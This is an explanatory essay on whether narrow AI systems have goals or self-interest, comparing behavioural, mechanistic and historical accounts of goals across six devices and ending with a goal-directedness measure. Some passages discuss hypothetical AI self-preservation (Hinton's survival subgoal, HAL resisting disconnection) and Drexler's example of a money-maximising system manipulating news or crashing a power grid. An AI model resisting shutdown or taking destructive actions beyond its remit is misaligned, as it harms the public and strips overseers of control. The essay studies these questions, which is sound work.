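# Whether Narrow AI Systems Have Goals or Self-Interest, and What That Means for Predicting Them

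## Narrow AI and the argument that it is predictable because it wants nothing

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess, sorting e-mail or setting prices. "Narrow" describes the range of tasks, not the level of skill. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, the computer scientist Yann LeCun points out that a $30 gadget can beat its owner at chess. Some narrow systems cover more than one task. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

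A single general-purpose language model in 2026, trained on an enormous body of text, can draft a contract, translate a poem or repair a program, and the user sets the task in words at the moment of use. Developers also use these models to build agents, programs that carry out multi-step plans by running code or operating a web browser. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) observes that people still specify most of these agents' goals from outside, while the system works out the sub-goals and the plan. The designers of a narrow system, by contrast, usually fix the task, and with it the range of possible outputs, before anyone uses the system.

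People often argue that narrow AI systems want nothing for themselves and are therefore predictable. Whether that follows depends partly on how the systems acquire their behaviour, so a few machine learning terms need defining first.

### How narrow systems come by their behaviour

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick an output or action for each input. An engineer can write a thermostat's policy in one line: turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 20. In machine learning, a training procedure produces the rule instead, by adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the rule they encode scores well.

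The score is the training signal, a number that training pushes down (a loss) or up (a reward). A common loss for a spam filter is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the correct answer. If the filter gives a message a 0.9 probability of being spam and the message is spam, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the message is a genuine letter from a bank, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, and training adjusts the parameters much more strongly. Once in service, the filter usually sorts messages with the parameters it already has, without computing a loss. Knowing what the training signal favoured therefore doesn't establish what the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything.

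This kind of training, on examples paired with the right answer, is called supervised learning. It scores each output separately, so how the filter sorts Monday's message doesn't affect its score on Tuesday's.

Reinforcement learning rewards a system over a sequence of actions, so an action can be valuable for what it makes possible later. In chess the result comes only at the end of the game, and training has to spread the credit for it back over the individual moves, as LeCun explains to Manyika. Pricing can work the same way. Suppose a shop can hold its price and earn 100 today and 100 tomorrow, or cut it and earn 80 today and 150 tomorrow because customers come back. Reinforcement learning typically multiplies later rewards by a discount factor, say 0.9. Holding is then worth 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 and cutting is worth 80 + 0.9 × 150 = 215, so cutting is better even though it earns less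 today.

Search, unlike training, can happen while the system is in use. The system generates candidate actions, evaluates where they lead and picks the best. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means about 27,000 lines of play, and looking six ahead means more than 700 million. Strong programs examine only some of these lines, using one component to propose promising moves and another to evaluate the resulting positions. Search doesn't require learning, and many trained systems don't use it.

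### Six test cases

Six devices make useful test cases. Hardly anyone would call the calculator or the thermostat AI today, but they show that even a very simple device can raise the question of whether it has goals or self-interest.

- A pocket calculator applies a fixed arithmetic procedure to the keys that someone presses. Nobody trained it, and its answers have no effect on what it receives next.
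- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point and turns the heating on or off. Its output changes the temperature that it reads a few minutes later.
- A spam filter gives each incoming message a probability of being spam and moves the likely ones to a junk folder. It got its policy by supervised learning from messages that people had labelled.
- A chess engine searches through possible continuations and plays the move that leads to the best-scoring positions. Programmers wrote the scoring rule in some engines, while others learned theirs from games against themselves.
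- A pricing algorithm sets a seller's prices from data on demand, stock and competitors. The version meant here learns by reinforcement learning with profit as its reward, so a price can pay off through the way customers and rivals respond to it.
- A robot vacuum cleaner maps a room, cleans it and drives back to its charger when the battery runs low. Its designers put in the charging rule, which keeps the machine running.

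These cases vary in agency as well as in sophistication. Chai and Railton describe agency by seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They are willing to call a "smart" vacuum cleaner a low-grade agent, like the sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place to anchor on a reef. They note that image classifiers and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, do not usually count as agents, because these systems only predict and categorise. The spam filter belongs with the classifiers, so it may involve far more learning than the vacuum cleaner and still be much less of an agent.

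### The argument in four steps

Written out, the popular argument runs as follows.

1. Narrow AI systems have no self-interest.
2. So they have no goals of their own.
3. What makes an AI system hard to predict is that it pursues goals of its own.
4. So narrow AI systems are predictable.

Whether narrow AI systems have goals "of their own" depends mostly on what that phrase means. A goal might be a system's own because the system's behaviour is organised around it, because the system rather than a user set it, or because reaching it is good for the system. A chess engine has a goal in the first and weakest sense, since it steers toward checkmate however its opponent replies, but it did not choose that goal and does not benefit from winning.

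The argument needs "goals of its own" to mean one thing in the second premise and another in the third. The step from "no self-interest" to "no goals of its own" works only if a system's own goals are those that are good for it. But the third premise is then less plausible, since a chess engine is hard for a human opponent to predict because it is so effective at reaching checkmate, whether or not checkmate does it any good. If "own" instead covers any goal that organises the system's behaviour, the third premise is more plausible, but the chess engine is a counterexample to the second because it has such a goal without having self-interest.

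The last step also has a gap. Even if having goals of its own makes a system hard to predict, it follows that a system without them is predictable only if nothing else causes unpredictability. A rolling die has no goals and is still hard to predict. The spam filter has no goals either, yet its developers may be unable to say, without running it, how it will classify a kind of message that was missing from its training examples. LeCun describes the same weakness in language models trained on experts' answers, which can look brilliant and then fail on an elementary point because nobody trained them on that version of the question.

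A goal can also make a system easier to predict. If a thermostat has a goal, that goal lets us predict that the room will end up near 20 degrees, whatever the weather. A robot vacuum cleaner behaves as if it looks after itself, and its owner soon learns when it will head for the charger. Predicting a system can mean predicting its individual actions or the result they lead to. A club player facing a strong chess engine can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict the engine's next move. Chai and Railton credit AlphaZero with entirely novel moves, which surprised people but left no doubt that the program was trying to win.

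### Who holds which part

The best-known defence of the first premise is evolutionary. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun made it in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that intelligence in animals arose by natural selection because it helped them survive and reproduce, and that those ends are hardwired as instincts in even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need of a survival instinct. On this view, people conflate intelligence with dominance because the two went together in our own ancestry. If we had descended from orangutans, which live mostly alone, we might see no link. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy preprint, presents this as the optimists' reason for rejecting the analogy between humans and advanced AI.

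The evolutionary argument removes one source of a drive to survive, but it does not rule out others. Engineers gave the vacuum cleaner its charging routine without natural selection, and a system that plans might protect itself as an instrumental goal, one pursued only because it helps to reach another goal. A drive might also matter even if it is uncommon. When LeCun told the journalist Billy Perrigo that a desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, Perrigo replied, in *Scrutinizing Meta’s Top AI Scientist*, that the people who have that desire are nevertheless the ones who end up in power.

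Writers were still making this argument in 2026. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, contrasts real systems with the shipboard computer in the film *2001*, which pleads with an astronaut not to disconnect it. A month later, the science writer Amanda Gefter covered the subject in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in Quanta Magazine. In that article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares chatbots with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Nobody imagines that Sora, when asked for a video, first makes sure that no one can shut it off. Mitchell thinks people suspect chatbots of wanting to do this only because chatbots talk. Her comparison is good evidence about human intuitions, though it is weaker as evidence about machines.

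Gefter also gives the opposing view of Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun. Hinton holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Even if Hinton is right, his argument doesn't apply to a spam filter, which creates no subgoals, or to an ordinary chess engine, whose subgoals are all positions on a board. The first premise therefore looks safe for most of the six test cases, if it means that the system has no drive to survive for its own sake.

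These scientists do not go on to conclude that AI is predictable because it wants nothing. Gefter concludes that present systems show no evidence of goals, desires or a will to survive. But Mitchell goes on to warn that people trust AI systems with things they should not, and that a system with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it were only playing a role. She sees no drive in such a system, but does not infer that it is predictable. Zador and LeCun deny the survival instinct and add that intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They therefore assume that the machine will be working toward some goal.

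LeCun is the scientist most often cited for the view that machines have no wish to dominate, but he also thinks every useful machine has an objective. He was blunter about this in February 2026, after a summit in Delhi where, by his account, his fellow laureate Yoshua Bengio argued that AI systems should make predictions without any goal, because goals could give them drives and desires. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes LeCun's post in response: "I don't think any system can do anything useful without an objective."

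*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a different reassurance, based on the limits of a system's task. It proposes thinking of AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a job of limited scope and duration. In translation, the standard example, a system turns one string of text into another, and then the episode is over. Knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry would improve the translation, but Drexler sees no reason why it should widen the system's aim. Google's translation system, he writes, "has no goal beyond translating a given sentence". This describes the goal as narrow but does not deny that the system has one. Drexler adds that organisms need continuous existence, self-modification and agency in the wider world, while these are optional for engineered systems, which are judged by whether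 they are fit for purpose.

Drexler comes closer than the others to the conclusion that narrow systems are predictable, since he says that stable products with a specific purpose are well suited to thorough testing before release. But their predictability comes mainly from the limits on the task, and the absence of self-interest adds very little. He illustrates this with a reinforcement learning system that has read and write access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. Such a system might bet on a fall in prices and then cause it by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Its objective is as simple as a pricing algorithm's, and it never acts for its own good. The pricing algorithm is less dangerous because it can only post prices.

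Others doubt that services would stay within such limits. In *Book Review*, a 2019 Slate Star Codex post about the report, the blogger Scott Alexander summed up its appeal by saying that even a superintelligent Google Translate would only be a translation app, with no wish to become better at translating. He then wondered whether training in simulated worlds might produce agent-like drives anyway, and whether a highly competent system might need to choose for itself what to examine next. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* argues that someone could turn a planning tool into an agent just by instructing it to keep finding actions that make a goal more likely and to carry them out. These objections concern how long a capable system will remain narrow, and are not evidence that a spam filter already has a goal.

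Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, starts from the opposite premise, that AI systems do have goals. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" that AI has followed since its beginnings, in which designers build systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. On this view, a machine's goal is the objective its designers give it, rather than something it might one day develop. Russell sees a danger here because people can rarely state an objective completely and correctly. A seller who gives a pricing algorithm the objective of profit may not want it to triple the price of bottled water during a flood, but the algorithm has no access to that unstated condition. The result can be bad even if the algorithm has no self-interest.

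However, the standard model uses the word "objective" for several different things, which hides differences that matter for prediction. A chess engine compares positions against its objective every time it moves. A spam filter's objective was a loss that guided its training and is absent when the filter sorts mail. A pocket calculator's objective exists only in the minds of the people who designed it and use it.

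Drexler gives a reason for caution about such descriptions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, picking the action *a* with the highest value of Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) *u*(*o*), where *p* is the probability of each outcome *o* and *u* measures its worth. But these conditions are easy to meet. If *u* is the same for every outcome, every action has the same expected utility, so any behaviour counts as maximising. A system that never acts also meets the conditions, as does one that acts only once, since it has no chance to be inconsistent. A calculator could therefore count as a perfectly rational agent. To distinguish the chess engine from the calculator, an account of goals needs a stricter condition. One possibility is that treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs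 and desires must actually help to predict it, which is the idea behind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Another, suggested by Nicholas Shea's work on purposes, is that the purpose must belong to the system and not just to its makers.

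## What it takes for a system to have a goal

Philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a stricter condition in a system's behaviour, its internal workings and its history. None of their answers has become standard. Philosophers usually accept that an agent must have goals, so an account of agency is often also an account of goals. But *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that AI research still has no agreed definition of "agent". OpenAI applies the word to systems that complete tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic applies it to systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools.

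### Goals as patterns in behaviour

The behavioural account goes back to Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) sets out three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails and only the physical stance works.

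Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett thinks only a few of the legal moves in a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen, are worth considering. An opponent who assumes that a chess engine is trying to win can therefore ignore the rest without seeing its code. If the engine would lose a rook a few moves after taking a knight, it probably won't take the knight. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just means being reliably predictable in this way.

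Dung applies this idea to AI in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024). On Dung's account, a system has a goal when attributing that goal helps someone predict, understand or control what the system does. The attribution helps if the system reaches certain states, in itself or its surroundings, from many different starting points and restores them when something disturbs them.

A pocket calculator doesn't meet this condition. Someone who types 7 × 8 can predict the answer from arithmetic and the assumption that the calculator works. Supposing that it also has the goal of being right adds nothing, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. A chess engine does meet the condition. In Dung's example, attributing to the engine the goal of capturing the opponent's queen can sometimes make sense of a series of moves that look unrelated. If the queen retreats, the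 engine changes its moves to follow it, as someone who has attributed that goal will expect.

Having a goal in this minimal sense is only the beginning of agency for Dung, who describes agency along five dimensions.

- Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, is the condition just described. All living things meet it, including bacteria, which reliably move away from harmful substances.
- Autonomy is the ability to act without someone deliberately setting the system going. It is greater in a system that relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designers put in.
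- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. An engine that displays its moves for a person to play on a wooden board has very little.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period. Dung counts it only in systems that can learn which actions lead to which results.
- Intentionality is acting for reasons, which in Dung's proposal takes beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. None of the six test cases comes close to this.

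Dung thinks a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to score on any of the other four dimensions of agency. A chess engine can therefore have a goal while being a very limited agent. Oddly, a hand-coded engine that searches twelve moves ahead does not score on planning if it cannot learn.

### Does this let in too much?

A common objection is that almost anything has a goal by this standard. Dennett raises it himself, using the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that we learn nothing new from this prediction, because we already knew the lectern would not move and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

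The thermostat is a harder case because it brings the room back to about 20 degrees after someone opens a window. A person who knows nothing about its wiring can predict this by treating it as wanting the room warm. Dennett counts it as a system with beliefs and desires, though a very poor example of one. He points out that its states have little to do with heat, since the same control mechanism connected to different equipment could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

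Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks Dennett should have excluded the thermostat, and proposes a "unity condition" that would do so: we may explain behaviour by wants and beliefs only if doing so groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we can describe everything it does without mentioning food. Another animal might get its food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have only one thing in common, which is that the animal could do something to get food and did something that tends to get it.

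The chess engine does well on this test. It may give up a pawn in one position and retreat a bishop in another, and the only useful thing these moves have in common is that they improve its chances of winning. The thermostat fails because the same kind of reading closes the same switch every time it turns on the heating. Bennett's condition is a matter of degree, though he adds that some things don't meet it at all. The condition improves on Dung's version because it explains why the thermostat seems a much less convincing example of a system with a goal than the chess engine, and applying it still requires no knowledge of how either system works inside.

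Another worry is that the behavioural account makes goals depend on the observer. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to treat it as an agent. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that the same might be true of humans, imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from the physics of particles alone. If a system has goals only when an observer finds it useful to treat it as having them, then people would have none from the Martians' point of view.

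Dennett's reply to Nozick is also the best argument for the behavioural account. He imagines a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and Martians who can predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would have missed a real pattern, which we can describe only by saying what the broker was trying to do. Dennett says that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Dung agrees that minimal goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour and does not exist only relative to an interpreter.

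However, some patterns are too trivial to matter. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. By the same reasoning, a goal that an observer invents to fit past behaviour is useful only if it also helps predict behaviour that the observer has not yet seen.

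In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that appealing to objective patterns does not settle whether a system has a goal. Their main example is a mouse heading for a piece of cheese in a maze. Its route fits the goals of eating that piece, eating any cheese and no longer being hungry. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes. Wandering at random then works as well as any other way of reaching the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing it depends on how the modeller has set up the problem. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness, such as the numerical one they criticise, shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

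Their examples show that behaviour is often consistent with more than one goal, but they don't show that there is no objective difference between the mouse and a stone. Dennett already allows that two interpretations might predict equally well, and he regards that as an objective fact too. In a narrow domain, a further test can often distinguish between the possible goals. To find out whether a chess engine plays to win or only to avoid losing, someone can give it positions that offer a choice between a safe draw and a risky attack. Such a test is harder to find for a pricing algorithm, because maximising this month's profit, maximising this year's profit and staying ahead of a rival may all lead to the same prices for as long as anyone is watching.

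List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes a position between the behavioural account and one based on a system's inner workings. He defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way based on states such as beliefs and desires. A desire can be a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states. List takes it as evidence that a system is an agent if we can explain it well by treating it as one, especially if we can't explain it well otherwise. Explaining a system well this way doesn't make it an agent, just as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. List thinks we have good reasons to see many AI systems as agents in this sense, and that their agency can be rich or narrow. He does not think a low-level description of the algorithm rules out agency, any more than a description of neurons rules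 it out in people.

### Goals as part of the mechanism

If predictable behaviour is only a sign of a goal, the goal itself must be something inside the system. The best argument for looking inside is that behaviour can mislead. A weak chess program may lose nearly every game even though it chooses each move by estimating how likely that move is to lead to checkmate. And a program that stored an expert's reply to every position in a simple endgame would play towards checkmate without representing checkmate.

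Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, contrasts instrumentalist accounts of goal-directedness, such as Dennett's, with realist ones. Instrumentalists hold that a system represents a goal if it shows the right pattern of behaviour, while realists require it to contain real internal representations and compute with them. Shea uses "outcome-directedness" for what behaviour alone can establish and reserves "goal-directedness" for systems with such representations. The endgame program is outcome-directed but not goal-directed. Shea also thinks a realist account of agency should require some coherence among a system's goals.

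A more exact condition comes from the distinction between goal-directed and habitual control, which researchers also use to study animal behaviour. As Dung defines it, a system under goal-directed control represents how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes. It combines the two to calculate an expected value for each possible action, then picks the action with the highest value. A system under habitual control stores a learned value for each action in each situation, but does not represent the outcomes that make an action worth taking.

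In the earlier pricing example, holding the shop's price earned 100 today and was worth 190 over the two days, while cutting it earned only 80 today but was worth 215 over both. A habitual system stores only the two-day totals, whereas a goal-directed system stores the information used to calculate them, including how a price cut affects tomorrow's sales and what those sales are worth.

Now suppose the owner decides to close the shop for good tonight. Once someone enters this fact, the goal-directed system gives tomorrow's sales a value of zero, compares 100 with 80 and holds the price. The habitual system still has 215 stored against 190, so it cuts the price, and it will keep doing so until further experience changes its numbers. Psychologists run similar tests on animals, called outcome devaluation experiments. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive and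 then see whether the rat keeps pressing.

On the strict version of the internal account, a system has a goal only if it represents the value of outcomes separately from what causes them and combines the two to choose actions. A hand-coded chess engine meets this condition almost perfectly. It uses the rules of chess to compute which position each move leads to, and a scoring rule to rate how good that position is. If a programmer doubles the value of a bishop in the scoring rule, the engine will start protecting its bishops in the next game without retraining.

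Calling a number in a machine's memory a representation of a goal still needs some justification. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that an internal state that guides action counts as a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome as conditions change, and does so without being tied to any particular behaviour. Ward concludes that researchers should attribute such representations much more sparingly. By this test, there is a strong case for counting a chess engine's scoring rule as a representation, because it bears on every move the engine might make. The case for a thermostat's set point is weak, because it only helps to decide whether a single switch opens or closes.

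The hardest case for the internal account is a system that pursues something effectively by habit. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games as well as people, chose its actions from learned estimates of their value. It was not designed to have a separate model of what its actions would lead to. Yet such a program can pass up points now to reach a part of the game where it can score more. Under the strict condition it has no goal, although anyone watching would say it was playing for points. Dung avoids this result by treating goal-directed control as a higher grade of goal-directedness, so DQN still has a goal in the minimal sense.

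It can also be hard to tell which kind of control a trained system has. DQN's training method is model-free, meaning that it does not require the system to learn a model of its environment. But *General agents need world models*, a 2025 machine learning paper, points to growing evidence that model-free agents may learn such models anyway, and perhaps ways of planning with them. Knowing that a system's training was model-free is therefore not enough to show that it lacks goals in the strict sense. Someone has to examine the trained network, which is much more work than watching it play.

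### Goals as a product of learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a historical account, arguing that whether a system has goals depends on how it came to produce its outputs. He starts from a popular theory of biological function, on which the heart's function is to pump blood because that is why natural selection kept hearts. Learning can create functions in a similar way, by keeping the features of a system that have good effects. But the heart does not pursue a goal, so having a function is not enough to have one.

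To find what else is needed, Butlin compares DQN with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. AlexNet is a problem for an earlier theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that an agent must learn to respond to internal states because those states track something in the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, but so does AlexNet, which learned to output "panda" when an internal pattern that correlates with pandas appears. Butlin thinks it is wrong to call AlexNet an agent, since it classifies images but isn't trying to achieve anything.

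Butlin attributes the difference between AlexNet and DQN to the feedback they received in training. AlexNet's training, like a spam filter's, supplied the right answer for each input, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. DQN was never given the right action and received only the change in score and the next screen, both of which depended partly on its own action. To do well, it had to learn which actions would lead to situations where it could score later. Butlin calls this being sensitive to instrumental value.

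DQN's learning method, Q-learning, does this by passing credit backwards from later rewards to earlier actions. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the system's estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the method changes the estimate in the direction of an error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose the shop's pricing algorithm initially values a price cut at 80, the amount it earns today, but has already learned that the next day will be worth 150. The error is then 80 + 0.9 × 150 − 80 = 135. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the first raises the estimate to 93.5. After 17 updates the estimate passes 190, the value of holding the price, and the algorithm starts choosing the cut.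 It now cuts the price because of the reward this makes possible the next day, even though it may have no representation of the next day's customers.

Butlin's full condition has two parts. The system must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. That process must also use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. Butlin intends this as an account of both agency and goals, so all agents, and only agents, have goals in this sense.

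This also rules out some systems that are not classifiers. In a bandit problem, a system learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest reward, but its choices never change the situation it faces. Butlin says that systems for solving these problems are not generally agents. Translation programs that compare several possible sentences before producing one don't qualify either, because they don't choose a sentence for its effect on what they will have to translate next. A reinforcement learning system that engineers have stopped training still qualifies, because its past learning continues to explain what it does.

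The best argument for the historical account is that it gives a principled basis for calling reinforcement learning systems agents but not classifiers, as machine learning researchers usually do. Butlin argues that accounts based on reasoning at the moment of action have trouble with this distinction. Neither AlexNet, a classifier, nor DQN, a reinforcement learning system, does much reasoning before producing an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

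Hand-coded chess engines are the hardest case for this account. Butlin says that a system that plans with a model supplied by its programmers is not an agent, because such planning involves no learning. Programmers write both the rules and the scoring system of a traditional engine, so on this account it would have no goal, although it can look many moves ahead and beat almost any human player.

The result looks stranger when we compare three engines that always play the same moves. Programmers wrote the first engine's scoring rule, the second learned by playing against itself, and the third learned to copy the second's moves through supervised learning. On Butlin's view, only the second engine has a goal. He explicitly accepts this about the third, because the instrumental value of its moves explains only where its training data came from. He also accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica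 of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent, because it has no history of learning.

Dung takes the opposite view, that an account of agency should be somewhat neutral about origins, since evolution, design and other processes might all produce agents. Dung's position is more useful for prediction. An opponent who expects all three engines to play for checkmate will do equally well against each of them, and learning which one is the copy would not improve the opponent's forecasts as long as the engines' moves stay the same. Butlin's account better explains why a trained system behaves as it does.

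The two do not always compete. Butlin aims to distinguish the standards of success that apply to agents from those that apply to things like hearts. He says he is not trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or what separates goal-directed from habitual behaviour in animals.

### The six test cases compared

The table applies Dung's behavioural condition, the strict condition of goal-directed control and Butlin's historical condition to the six devices.

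| Test case | Behaviour: does attributing a goal help? | Mechanism: does it choose by the value of outcomes? | History: did it learn from the later effects of its outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Barely | No | No |
| Spam filter | Probably not | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Only if it taught itself |
| Pricing algorithm | Yes | Only if it plans with a model of the market | Yes |
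| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Partly | Borderline |

Under all of these accounts, a calculator has no goal and a self-taught chess engine that searches has one, so the disputes are about systems in between.

A thermostat weakly meets the behavioural test for having a goal because it restores a temperature after a disturbance, but it fails that test if we add Bennett's unity condition. It fails the mechanism test because it reacts to a reading without comparing a warm room with a cold one. It also fails the history test because nobody trained it.

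It is uncertain whether the spam filter's behaviour shows that it has a goal, because Dung's examples conflict. Like the calculator, the filter has no state that it seeks out or maintains. But Dung also says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Such a model also just turns an input into an output, so it is unclear why sorting messages accurately couldn't be a goal too. The reason for excluding the calculator seems the better guide, because knowing which messages the filter learned from helps us predict how it will sort the next one more than supposing that it aims to be accurate.

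A hand-coded chess engine is one of the clearest examples of goal-directed control, but on Butlin's account it has no goal, only because it doesn't learn.

If the pricing algorithm uses Q-learning, it has the history that Butlin's account requires, but it may store only a value for each price in each state of the market, which is habitual control. If it also learns a model of how customers and rivals respond, and plans with that model, it has a goal on all three accounts. A simpler pricing program might treat every sale as a separate bandit problem. It would then have no goal on Butlin's account, although its owner could still predict it fairly well by assuming that it seeks profit. A customer who sees only the prices may be unable to tell these programs apart.

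The robot vacuum cleaner finds its charger from anywhere in the room and steers around a chair that wasn't there yesterday, so attributing a goal to it helps predict its behavior. If it calculates its route on a map, it represents both the charger and the movements that lead there. But it meets the condition on mechanism only in part, because a fixed rule sends it to the charger when the battery is low and it never weighs charging against cleaning. For the condition on history, Butlin excludes a robot programmed to move efficiently through a particular maze, because it learned nothing. The vacuum cleaner learns the layout of the room, but its designers set what it pursues and how, and no reward changes how it uses the map.

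### What "no goals of their own" can mean

The second premise of the popular argument was that narrow AI systems have no goals of their own. What this means and whether it is true depend on which account of goals we use.

On the behavioural account, the premise means that attributing a goal to a narrow system never helps to predict it. This is true of the calculator and probably of the spam filter, but false of the chess engine, the pricing algorithm and the vacuum cleaner. On this account, a goal is the system's own if it shows up in what the system does, and not only in what its user does. When an accountant uses a calculator to reduce a tax bill, the goal of a smaller bill shows up only in the accountant's choices.

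On the internal account, the premise means that narrow systems contain nothing that ranks outcomes and guides their choice of action. A goal that came from a programmer still belongs to the system if the system stores it and computes with it. The premise is therefore true of the calculator, the thermostat and the spam filter, and false of any chess engine that searches. We would have to examine the pricing algorithm to know whether the premise is true of it.

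On the historical account, a system's goal is its own if the system learned it from the consequences of its outputs. The premise that narrow AI systems have no goals of their own is then true of a hand-coded chess engine but false of a self-taught one. It describes older, hand-written AI much better than it describes systems trained by reinforcement learning.

None of these conditions requires that reaching the goal benefit the system, so "no goals of their own" does not follow from "no self-interest" on any of the three accounts. Perhaps the inference seems natural partly because it works better for people and animals. Dennett notes that when we take the intentional stance towards a person, we start by assuming the most basic desires, such as survival, comfort and the absence of pain. Someone who takes it towards a chess engine starts with the purpose people built it for, and can predict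 its moves without supposing that it wants to survive.

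## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Dennett's intentional stance suggests that a system has a goal when attributing one helps to predict it. If so, researchers should be able to measure how much it helps. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

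### Scoring a mouse

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or its right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Working out its score takes five steps.

1. Model the situation causally, as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The position of the cheese affects which way the mouse goes, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese.
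2. Choose a variable to treat as the decision and a goal to test. The decision here is the mouse's move. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. Work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.
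4. Find the member of this family of policies that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
5. Compare the accuracy of its predictions with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability.

When there is only one decision, all the policies in step 3 have the same form:

π′(*d* | *s*) = exp(β*u*(*d*, *s*)) / Σ exp(β*u*(*d*′, *s*))

Here π′(*d* | *s*) is the probability of choosing option *d* after observing *s*, *u*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of that choice, and the sum runs over all options *d*′. The policy chooses at random when β is zero and picks the better option more reliably as β grows. With β = ln 2, or about 0.69, going to the cheese has a weight of exp(β) = 2 and going the other way has a weight of exp(−β) = 0.5. The predicted probability of going to the cheese is then 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8, which matches the mouse's behavior exactly.

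The score is

MEG(π, *U*) = max E[Σ (log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*))]

where π is the system's actual policy and *U* is the utility function. The maximum is over the policies π′ in the family, and the sum is over the system's decisions. For each decision, *d* is the option the system chooses, *s* is what it observes beforehand and *n* is the number of options. E stands for the average over the situations and choices that arise when the system follows π.

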